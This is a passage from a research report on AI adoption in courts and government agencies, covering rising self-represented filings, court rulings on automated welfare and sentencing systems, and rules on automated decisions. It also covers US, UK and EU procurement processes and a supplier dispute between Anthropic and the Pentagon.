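| 2005–2022, average | 23,210 | about 11% |
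| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million filings with somewhat different exclusions, and found that self-represented plaintiffs brought 22.3% of cases in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their share rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterwards it rose by about three points a year, though with no clear jump at the release itself. Cases brought by lawyers fell only slightly, so many of the new cases probably would not have been filed otherwise.

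Each case also generates more docket entries. In the 54 districts with full records, Shah and Levy counted the entries that self-represented cases generated in their first 180 days. By spring 2025, the number of these entries per court was 158% above its earlier average. Entries per case had risen by 38%, which implies that the number of cases had risen by nearly 90%. Where both sides have lawyers, entries per case are up 23%.

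Docket entries are a poor measure of judges' time, because some take seconds and software generates others. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), by a former member of a Minneapolis defence firm, describes longer complaints and more motions that looked professional but were legally unsound. So far, though, the federal courts are keeping up. Self-represented cases take no longer to finish than they did before the pandemic, and judges dismiss about 63% of those that end within 180 days, compared with 60% before.

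State courts hear most American cases, and AI is spreading through their filings too. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. That figure excludes debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Among people without lawyers, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). These figures measure how people write complaints, so they can't show whether people are filing more of them.

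Other counts of filings are patchier:

- The law firm Fisher Phillips found that employment suits by self-represented people rose by 49% in 2025, as Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports. The firm defends employers.
- Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 self-represented proceedings to judges in 2025–26, up from 477 the year before. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures don't link the rise to AI.
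- The federal court in Colorado expects its civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) attributes this to petitions from immigration detainees as well as to AI-assisted suits.

### Whether AI caused the rise

Finding AI text in a complaint doesn't prove that the case was filed because of AI. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes this point in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, noting that people now use AI to write everything and that nobody has established how many suits would not have been filed without it. He suggests consumer debt and defaults as another cause of the increase, and points out that self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, around the Great Recession. Georgetown Law criticises Shah and Levy for ignoring the economy.

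Hardship is unlikely to explain most of the growth in self-represented federal cases, which rose 52% in the two years to fiscal 2025, four times the recession-era rise in a third of the time. The new filers also seem less poor than earlier ones. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of cases with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with his filing counts, this implies that cases with a waiver grew by roughly 30% and cases without one by roughly 70%.

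The types of case also suggest that AI contributed to the rise, though less strongly than they first appear to. Shah and Levy found the rise concentrated in "simple" categories such as civil rights and foreclosure, and nearly absent from "complex" ones such as patents. But they sorted the categories by how often people had represented themselves before AI, so any cause that multiplied self-represented cases by the same factor in every category would add the most percentage points where the share was already high. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of AI-flagged complaints came from apparent first-time filers, compared with 70% of the others, which is modest evidence that AI is bringing in new people and not just helping habitual litigants file more.

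Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that AI-text detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. False flags look rare in Shah and Levy's sample, where the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023. If it missed paraphrased AI text, their figure of 18% of complaints for early 2026 is too low. Settings may matter more than either problem, since the Stanford researchers could make one detector flag anything from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints. They calibrated their own estimate on filings in which judges had found fake citations.

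AI probably caused much of the federal rise, given the size and timing of the increase, but there is no sound estimate of how much. The courts' workload may also have grown less than the number of cases. Cohen-Sasson found that 48% of AI-flagged complaints ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of the others.

### What a feedback loop would do to a forecast

Suppose people with chatbots file more cases, the extra work pushes courts to adopt AI, and faster courts attract still more cases. Adoption by litigants and adoption by courts would speed each other up. The growth rate k would rise over time, so a logistic curve fitted to the early years would put the midpoint too late.

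Extra filings could instead slow adoption if they take up the time of the people who would have introduced the new tools. If 10% of a court system's judges use AI now, the ceiling is 100%, and the logistic growth rate k is 0.5 a year, half of the judges will use it in 4.4 years. If pressure raises k to 0.7, that takes 3.1 years, and if overload cuts k to 0.3, it takes 7.3. The evidence on caseloads doesn't show which is more likely, so it is a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to move its date earlier.

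The effect of rising caseloads is even less certain in agencies. Shah and Levy expect federal agencies to struggle as defendants, especially in immigration and benefits cases. But Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share of immigration and Social Security cases had fallen.

Electronic filing is little help in estimating the loop's strength, because it made complaints easier to deliver but people still had to write them themselves.

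## Court rulings and legal rules that stop, delay or permit AI

Governments under pressure to save money or clear cases have sometimes automated decisions before finding out whether the law allowed it. The resulting court cases give a rough idea of how long an unlawful system can run before someone stops it. Most of the best-known cases concern rule-based automation rather than AI, but judges would probably raise the same objections to a system that learned from data.

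### Five systems that ended up in court

The table dates each system from the start of general use to the ruling or withdrawal that settled whether it could continue.

| System | Launch | First court challenge | Ruling or withdrawal | Outcome | Years from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands | January 2014 | March 2018 | February 2020 | court struck down the law behind it | 6.1 |
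| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | February 2019 | November 2019 | government conceded and stopped | 4.4 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | April 2015 | August 2015 | state stopped automatic fraud findings | 1.8 |
| Home-care algorithm, Arkansas | January 2016 | 2016 | May 2018 | court struck down the rule behind it | 2.4 |
| COMPAS, Wisconsin (*State v. Loomis*) | 2012 | appeal, 2015 | July 2016 | court allowed it, with warnings | about 4 |

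SyRI linked Dutch agencies' records on people's work, taxes, housing and much else, and flagged some people for a fraud investigation. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a pressing need. But the state refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour to it. The judges could not check the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and they ruled that a system nobody could verify violated the right to private life.

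SyRI's launch date is debatable, because Dutch fraud teams used it or its precursors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, before it had its own legal basis. It was not widely used afterwards. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that five municipalities asked for a SyRI analysis in its first five years, but only two of the projects went ahead.

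Robodebt was far larger. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared it with the income she had reported to the benefits agency. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$13,000 for the year averaged A$500 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden that much in every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded money back unless she could explain the difference.

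The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, made against about 433,000 people. Victoria Legal Aid (2019) announced the first court challenge in February 2019, for the nurse Madeleine Masterton, and a second in June, for Deanna Amato. It reports that on 25 November the government conceded in a letter to the court that the key steps in Amato's case were unlawful.

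Officials had been warned about income averaging. Justice Beach (2026) notes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that a tribunal had repeatedly rejected it and that the government had received legal advice against it. In June 2026 he approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021. The last payments are due in 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

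Michigan's MiDAS software looked for fraud in unemployment claims. When records conflicted, it sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked, and issued a finding of fraud if she didn't reply in time. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits. The agency's 2017 review found that 85% of about 40,000 findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 in which staff were involved. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but a 44% error rate suggests that staff involvement gave people little protection. Michigan's Supreme Court did not confirm until July 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages.

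In Arkansas, nurses decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed until January 2016, when the state began using an algorithm instead. Weekly care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours to 32. A state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm in May 2018 because the state hadn't properly consulted the public. Arkansas introduced a different assessment system about eight months later.

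COMPAS, the risk score challenged in *State v. Loomis*, is the only one of the five clearly based on weights learned from past data. Eric Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a formula its maker kept secret, and that statistics about groups denied him an individual sentence. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider the score, but not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings about the score's limits. The court probably allowed COMPAS because a judge made the decision, not because its method was better than the others'.

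The median time from launch to outcome is about four years. Counting Michigan's case up to the 2022 ruling raises its figure to 8.8 years and the median to 4.4. Much of the delay came before anyone sued, which took a little over four years for SyRI and more than three and a half for Robodebt. People first have to learn that software was involved, and the SyRI law didn't require the government to tell people it had flagged them.

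Five famous cases can't show how often courts stop automation, because systems that nobody challenged don't appear among them. The cases also stopped particular systems without ending automation in general. Arkansas replaced its system, and the Dutch parliament adopted a broader data-sharing law in 2024, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### What better AI could and couldn't fix

Robodebt failed because no statute let the Australian government infer someone's fortnightly income from a yearly total. Australian law already allowed computers to make social security decisions, and a clerk doing the same calculation by hand would also have acted unlawfully. Arkansas had skipped the consultation required to make its rule. A more capable model would not have helped either government, because Australia needed its legislature to grant the missing authority and the Arkansas agency still had to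 hold the consultation.

A better model could help agencies meet the duty to give reasons. In 2016 a federal judge found that Arkansas's notices didn't adequately explain why people were losing care hours, and a current language model could write each person a full explanation. That explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, an objection Posner has raised against AI judges. But courts can't inspect an official's thoughts either, so they mostly check whether the written reasons support the decision. Better software wouldn't necessarily have ended SyRI's secrecy, because the state chose to withhold the model.

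AI could probably help most with the lack of a real hearing. Michigan's questionnaire gave people little chance to explain a discrepancy, whereas a language model can ask follow-up questions at any hour and in many languages. A judge might still object that a hearing requires a person to listen. Due process requires an impartial decision-maker, but no American court seems to have decided whether that decision-maker has to be human.

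Discrimination and unlawful use of data are harder to fix by making a model more accurate. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had unlawfully used nationality in a model that learned to pick out risky claims for childcare benefits. The wider scandal, in which officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, brought down the government in January 2021. A more capable model may find stand-ins for nationality in other data, such as addresses, so the agency has to test for this. Courts may even accept the use of a sensitive factor because it improves accuracy, as Wisconsin's judges did when they allowed COMPAS to take account of sex.

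### Rules on decisions without a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. An agency that wants to fully automate such decisions therefore usually needs a statute that authorises it.

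In 2016, Germany passed a general rule that lets an agency issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision allows it for that kind of decision and the law leaves no discretion or room for judgement. The agency must also consider relevant facts a person reports that the program would miss, so a disputed unemployment claim like Ms Hall's would probably still reach an official in Germany. A parallel provision covers automatic tax assessments, but eight years after legislators allowed them, officials were still handling five in six income tax cases.

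The Court of Justice of the European Union made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could still apply in a benefits office where an official nearly always approves the machine's proposal. Some reviewed decisions would then need the same legal authority as unreviewed ones. The Hague District Court had left open whether Article 22 applied to SyRI, although it found that being flagged significantly affected a person's private life.

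Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general prohibition on fully automated decisions with a general permission. The person affected must be able to learn about the decision, respond to it, have a human intervene and contest the outcome. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health, religion or ethnicity. Asylum claims nearly always involve such data, so the change matters more for tax or licensing than for asylum. British benefits law had already allowed decisions by computer since 1998.

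### Rules on research, drafting and advice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI even when it only assists with decisions. It classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. High-risk systems must have risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight, among other things. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not high-risk, and there are exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks.

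These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Courts that want to adopt AI now can do so without paying to comply until then. Cautious courts may still wait, because a tool bought in 2026 might need expensive changes a year later.

Brazil's National Council of Justice issued its first rules on AI in courts in 2020, partly in response to international debates over *Loomis*. According to Ferrari and colleagues, those rules barred AI from criminal sentencing and risk assessment and allowed it elsewhere only as an aid. A second resolution, in March 2025, sorted tools by risk. It still bans predicting crime or reoffending from someone's personality or behaviour, and it forbids rulings that rest only on AI output. A judge must review AI-generated text before it goes into a decision.

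Judges in Brazil were using chatbots, and some courts were building their own AI systems, before the 2025 rules existed. Those rules require courts to register every AI tool on the council's platform, but most of the projects in the council's 2025 inventory were not registered there.

According to Scottish Legal News, the October 2026 position statement for England and Wales similarly bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled, so they can't paste a case into a public chatbot. But in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), the country's most senior civil judge predicts that lawyers and judges will use AI in every aspect of their work.

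American federal courts have no binding national rule on judges' use of AI, only interim guidance from 2025 that cautions against delegating core judicial functions. Their main rulemaking effort instead concerns when a party may present AI output as evidence without an expert to explain it. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that the committee studied AI evidence for three years, published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and then recommended no action for now. Most commenters thought the proposal's term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed over whether such evidence should always need an expert.

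Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version of the proposed evidence rule is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. For judges' own use of AI, having no rule works more like permission than prohibition, and most respondents to the federal survey had already tried AI.

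Older rules can still limit how courts use AI. California's code of judicial ethics forbids judges to investigate facts independently, and a language model may add facts from its training data that neither party put forward. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026) therefore argues that courts should restrict such tools to the case record and the relevant law. Schwartz, a California trial judge with about 930 civil cases and a third of a research attorney's time, wants courts to consider letting AI propose rulings, but she insists that a human judge remain responsible for every final decision.

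### Whether a judge has to be human

The constitutional argument for human judges starts with the texts that create courts. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges" and makes them independent. The US Constitution gives that power to courts whose judges hold office "during good Behaviour", which makes little sense for software. On this view, a judge is someone the state appoints, who answers for her decisions and can be removed for misconduct. The parties also have a right to be heard, which requires more than a machine processing their documents. A ruling by software would then have no legal force, however accurate it was.

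France has had a narrower statutory ban since 1978. When a court decision involves assessing a person's behaviour, the court may not base it on automated processing that profiles that person's personality.

Supporters of AI judges can argue that the parties may consent to them. People already agree to have private arbitrators decide their disputes, and US federal magistrate judges, who lack life tenure, can decide civil cases if both sides agree. The US Supreme Court accepted similar consent for bankruptcy judges in 2015, partly because life-tenured judges supervise them. The precedent therefore supports an AI judge only if a human court keeps real control over it.

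A right of appeal might also make AI rulings lawful. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a body that isn't a proper court may decide a civil dispute first, provided that a court can then examine all the facts and law afresh. Germany's automated payment orders already rely on a similar safeguard. If a right of appeal is enough, an AI ruling could serve as a proposal that becomes binding if nobody objects.

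Robodebt shows the risk of relying on appeals. People could challenge their debts before a tribunal, and some won, yet the government recovered money from about 381,000 of the 433,000 people affected, or 88%. Many had little money or legal help, and the government could take repayments from their benefits and tax refunds. Consent is a similarly weak safeguard if people must wait two years for a human judge but can get a machine's decision the same day.

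The reply is still convincing for small money claims between parties who can protect their own interests, as long as objecting is free and easy. It is much weaker for criminal cases, where the state is a party and a defendant in jail has a strong incentive to accept the quickest option. The constitutional argument is weaker for agencies, because their officials aren't judges and people can usually challenge a decision in court.

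### Where law delays and where it forbids

The effect of the rules depends on both the level of use and the body that decides.

| Level of use | Courts | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical use | generally permitted | generally permitted |
| Research and summary | permitted; EU duties from December 2027 | generally permitted |
| Drafting | permitted if the judge checks the text; EU duties may apply | generally permitted |
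| Reviewed decision | forbidden in Brazil and in England and Wales if AI determines the outcome; discouraged in US federal courts | usually permitted; EU duties for benefits, and possibly Article 22 |
| Unreviewed decision | effectively forbidden in contested cases | often needs a statute in the EU; broadly permitted in Britain with safeguards |

The law therefore mostly delays AI and adds to its cost for tasks up to and including drafting. In courts, it becomes a barrier when AI makes decisions for a human to review, although a ban on asking AI for the outcome is hard to enforce when a judge works alone. Agencies can go further than courts, but they need the right legal authority before they start.

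The time needed to change these rules depends largely on who makes them.

| Rule | Start of the process | Effect | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial AI guidance, England and Wales | April 2025 version | replaced October 2025 | 0.5 |
| German rule on automated decisions | cabinet draft, December 2015 | in force January 2017 | 1.1 |
| Brazil's second resolution | working group, late 2023 | fully in force July 2025 | about 1.6 |
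| Britain's relaxation | consultation, September 2021 | enacted June 2025 | 3.8 |
| GDPR | proposal, January 2012 | applied May 2018 | 6.3 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | proposal, April 2021 | due December 2027 | 6.6 |
| US evidence Rule 707 | study begun 2023 | mid-2029 at the earliest | at least 6 |

Judges who write their own guidance can revise it within months. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced a version that was six months old. Senior judges could therefore quickly lift bans that rest on such guidance, including the one on AI determining outcomes in English courts, if they changed their minds. Legislation took one to seven years in these examples, and Germany was fast partly because its change was narrow and tax offices wanted it.

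A constitutional ban would be much harder to lift. Germany can amend its Basic Law only with a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament, and has done so more than sixty times since 1949. The United States also needs three-quarters of the states to agree, and they last ratified an amendment in 1992.

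## Procurement rules, budgets and the time they take

Once the law allows a court or agency to use AI, it usually still has to buy the system. Buying one can take two years in the US government, whereas senior English judges replaced their AI guidance in six months. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases by four federal agencies. Most were unrelated to deciding cases, but one system helps the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) assess veterans' benefit claims.

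### How long each step takes

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants software that summarises appeal files. Its staff first write down what the software must do, find out what is for sale and get internal approval. They also need money, and federal agencies start planning a year's budget about 18 months before that fiscal year begins, although existing funds may cover a cheap product. The agency then invites bids and picks a supplier. Security staff check the software, lawyers settle the contract, technicians connect the software to the case management system, and caseworkers learn to use it.

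| Step | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Internal approval of a contract | up to a year | VA leaders' estimate |
| Invitation to bid until award, $250,000 to $50 million | 29 days | Defense Department median, 2022 |
| Invitation to bid until award, $50 million or more | 255 days | Defense Department median, 2022 |
| Whole process up to award | up to 2 years | VA leaders' estimate |
| Federal security approval | over a year in 2024, about five weeks in 2025 | official averages for cloud services |
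| Connection to the case management system | no official figure | installing CM/ECF took each federal court about ten months |
| Training | 20 hours | the course at two Brazilian offices |

The tender itself is often quick. The Defense Department medians come from a 2024 GAO report, and Federal News Network reports that the department's overall median fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022. Tools for courts and benefits offices rarely cost close to $50 million; Nevada's appeals project costs $2.6 million.

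These medians are consistent with the VA's two years because they leave out the time before the invitation to bid. VA leaders blamed much of the wait on market research and slow approval, and said that at this pace agencies were no longer buying innovation. The medians also include orders under existing contracts, which are probably much faster than new contracts.

If every agency took two years to buy AI, the midpoint of the adoption curve would come two years later, but the time from 10% to 90% adoption would stay the same. In practice, purchasing takes anywhere from weeks to years, and this variation also makes the curve flatter.

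### Security approval

Federal agencies normally use cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, a security review whose results many agencies can rely on. The General Services Administration (GSA 2025), the government's central buyer, reports that the average review took more than a year in mid-2024 and about five weeks a year later. It published these figures to celebrate its own reform.

The case of ChatGPT Enterprise suggests that the full wait is still longer than five weeks. FedRAMP opened a faster approval route for chatbots on 18 August 2025 and expected OpenAI's product to pass at the Low level, for data whose exposure would do limited harm, by early November (FedRAMP, 2025). OpenAI announced approval at the Moderate level, for more sensitive data, on 27 April 2026, just over eight months after the route opened (OpenAI, 2026). Part of that wait was for the new process itself, since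 FedRAMP granted its first Moderate approvals under the pilot only in March (FedRAMP, 2026). Each agency must still decide whether to authorise the product.

A specialised tool for benefits appeals would have difficulty qualifying for FedRAMP's faster approval route. FedRAMP reserves that route for chatbots that federal workers use routinely, and the supplier needs either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's chief information officers. The reform therefore helps general research and drafting tools more than software that proposes decisions.

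Approving updates can be slow too. FedRAMP (2025) quoted a critic who said that the older process often took 4 to 12 months to review a significant change to an approved product. AI companies can release several models in that time.

### The budget office's memoranda and the new contract clause

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI. The one on use, M-25-21, singles out "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. A tool that proposes who should get a benefit would almost certainly count as high-impact.

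M-25-22, the memorandum on buying AI, mostly adds work before and after the contract. Agencies should bring together experts from several fields, settle who owns the data, avoid dependence on one supplier and monitor the system in use. Under the memorandum, agencies should also share contract language and experience through a GSA repository, which could save later buyers time. But GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, and officials said they had to work out how to do it for themselves. When the federal courts introduced CM/ECF, by contrast, they sent a mentor to each court adopting the system.

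A third memorandum, M-26-04, added political conditions in December 2025. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), required agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in every new tender or order for a language model from then on, and to update their purchasing policies to match by 11 March 2026. The supplier must provide an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model or its data, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Large AI companies already publish most of this, so they should face little delay, but a reseller may need the developer's help. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its instructions in May, about two months after the deadline. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

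GSA has also drafted a standard contract clause for language models. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) dates the two drafts to 6 March and 17 June 2026. The first would have let the government use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and banned foreign AI components. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA backed away from both terms in the second draft.

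The final clause took effect on 19 October. It requires suppliers to disclose within seven days any change that materially worsens a model's accuracy or safety, and it allows the government to suspend use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It also overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's own agreements, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Standard text could shorten negotiations, although some suppliers may refuse the conditions.

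Most of these rules don't apply to American courts. OMB's memoranda bind executive agencies. The federal judiciary has its own unpublished guidance on buying AI, and state courts follow state or county rules. Courts avoid some paperwork but have less bargaining power. Ho and Martin want the federal judiciary to buy as a single customer, though they note that even then it might spend less than a mid-sized company that employs engineers.

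### Chatbots for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) made deals that let federal agencies use leading chatbots for almost nothing. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) lists prices of $1 per agency for OpenAI's ChatGPT, $1 for Anthropic's Claude and $0.47 for Google's Gemini. Anthropic's offer covered all three branches of government, so federal courts could use it. These agreements removed the need to negotiate prices and most of the budget problem, but agencies and courts still had to connect the chatbots to case files and train people.

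The nominal prices were temporary. OpenAI moved from a flat fee to charging by use in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Its new terms are a 50% discount until the end of 2028 with no minimum order, and federal, state and local courts can all take part (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI*). Anthropic followed in October with a 40% discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google's year of low prices ended on 15 November, and its deal was extended again (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

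Charging by use lets agencies start cheaply but makes heavy use hard to budget for. Federal AI use grew from late 2025 to autumn 2026 while prices were close to zero, so extending that trend may overestimate later growth. GSA says the deals reach about 3.5 million federal employees, but this figure counts everyone allowed to use the tools, including those who don't. OpenAI must now give GSA data on actual use, which would be much better evidence if GSA published it.

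### Britain's Procurement Act

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025, about 16 months after Parliament passed it. It replaced several fixed types of tender with a simple open procedure and a "competitive flexible procedure", in which the buyer designs the stages. A court service could use the flexible procedure to test rival AI tools on the same past case files before choosing one.

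With electronic documents, suppliers normally get at least 25 days to bid, and the buyer must usually wait eight working days between announcing the winner and signing. The legal minimum for an open tender is therefore about five weeks, plus the time to prepare it and assess the bids. The Act also requires more public notices, including some after the contract starts, which adds work but should make official adoption easier to trace. The Act covers the courts of England and Wales because the agency that runs them is part of the Ministry of Justice. Faster tendering alone wouldn't have solved the problems of the English court reform programme, which started before its systems were ready.

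| Rule or scheme | What it shortens | What it adds | Effect on courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's M-25-22 | little so far | expert teams, contract terms, monitoring | doesn't bind US courts |
| OMB's M-26-04 | nothing | supplier documents, reports of biased answers | doesn't bind US courts |
| Faster FedRAMP | security approval | automated security evidence | designed for executive agencies |
| GSA's AI clause | possibly negotiation | disclosure duties, right to suspend | probably applies when a court buys through GSA |
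| Chatbot agreements | tender and pricing | bills that vary with use | open to US federal courts, and OpenAI's to state courts |
| Procurement Act 2023 | tenders with several stages | public notices | covers courts in England and Wales |

### Ways to avoid a long tender

AI is entering government despite slow purchasing. GAO reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. Agencies can acquire some AI with little competitive bidding.

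A supplier can add AI to software that the customer already uses. GSA bought a program for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had never asked for. Judges get AI in a similar way through legal databases such as Westlaw and Lexis. But the contract may contain no terms on AI, which GAO warns can lead to unexpected costs or to a model that becomes less reliable without anyone checking. GSA's new clause partly addresses this, because it covers document tools with a built-in language model, and officials can add it to existing contracts.

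Very small contracts let an agency try several products before making a larger commitment. Maven, a US military programme that finds possible targets in satellite and aerial images, gave relatively small contracts to several AI companies before making larger purchases. Riverside's $10,000 court test is a civilian equivalent. But the purchasing process may still be long after a successful test. Maven's early contracts also set so few requirements that officials couldn't hold suppliers to weekly deliveries.

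An agency can also build its own system. GSA's USAi gives federal employees access to several companies' models through one government platform, and GSA tests new versions of the models to see whether they justify their often much higher prices. GSA chose to pay by use because it didn't expect most employees to use the platform much. USAi was free to agencies until September 2026, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). Brazil's courts have gone further, building most of their AI projects without outside partners.

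The two Brazilian offices that Gomes managed had no budget for AI. Staff used free chatbots and loaded the relevant rules and model documents into them. Data protection law barred the offices from exposing confidential disciplinary files to outside systems, so free tools suit legal research and standard wording better than summaries of real cases.

These routes are the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than e-filing did. A court couldn't receive electronic documents until it had installed a system for them, but a judge can start using AI when a supplier adds it to a legal database the judge already uses. Research and drafting tools benefit most from this. A tool that proposes decisions usually needs access to case files and testing on the agency's own cases, so it will probably spread at a pace closer to that of earlier court technology.

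### What goes wrong after the purchase

Agencies had dropped at least three of GAO's 13 systems by February 2026. One, at the VA, searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. The VA dropped it before it entered production because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) retired the other two. One assessed disaster damage from aerial images but had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and FEMA hadn't bought the right to share its results with state partners. The other helped write disaster plans. FEMA had bought it through an existing contract to meet a deadline, so it couldn't require the supplier to keep testing the system after the award.

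GAO doesn't say that these problems caused the FEMA retirements. It chose the 13 purchases for variety, so three in 13 isn't an estimate of the overall failure rate. The cases do show that a quick purchase can leave an agency without the contract terms it needs later.

A lack of skilled staff makes it harder to choose a supplier and to oversee one. VA officials buying the benefit claims system lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for comparing bids. Cybersecurity officials reported delays because they couldn't get enough data scientists to oversee their supplier.

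Poor data and old systems also hold projects back. Nikiforova and colleagues, whose review covers research up to 2024, asked 21 experts to check their list and settled on 13 data-related obstacles. They argue that some persist even when a technical solution exists, because organisations respond to rules, professional norms and what similar bodies are doing. Cloud computing faced similar obstacles. Of the 24 federal agencies GAO asked about buying it, 17 said they had to change how they managed technology to control its costs, and 15 said outdated purchasing rules got in the way. Neither study measures how many months each obstacle adds.

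### When a supplier and the government fall out

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon interrupted official use of Claude, a leading model. Anthropic's terms barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

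Courts then ruled differently on two separate legal grounds for excluding the company. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. This allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. GSA nevertheless expanded its own Claude agreement a month later, so Claude remained available to other parts of the government.

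The dispute concerned military work, but a benefits agency could lose a model in the same way. Replacing it through an ordinary new contract could take the two years that VA leaders describe, about four times the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removal. A tool that can switch between several companies' models, like the one being piloted in Los Angeles, would make the agency less vulnerable, although it would still have to test the replacement on its own cases.

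## Timelines computed from the records, and published predictions

The speed at which e-filing spread is a sensible first guess at how quickly AI will spread. How much to trust that guess depends on how accurate the same method would have been in the past.

### Growth rates from three records

On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rises by the growth rate k every year. Two points on a record are enough to calculate it:

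k = [ln(p2/(1 − p2)) − ln(p1/(1 − p1))] / (t2 − t1)

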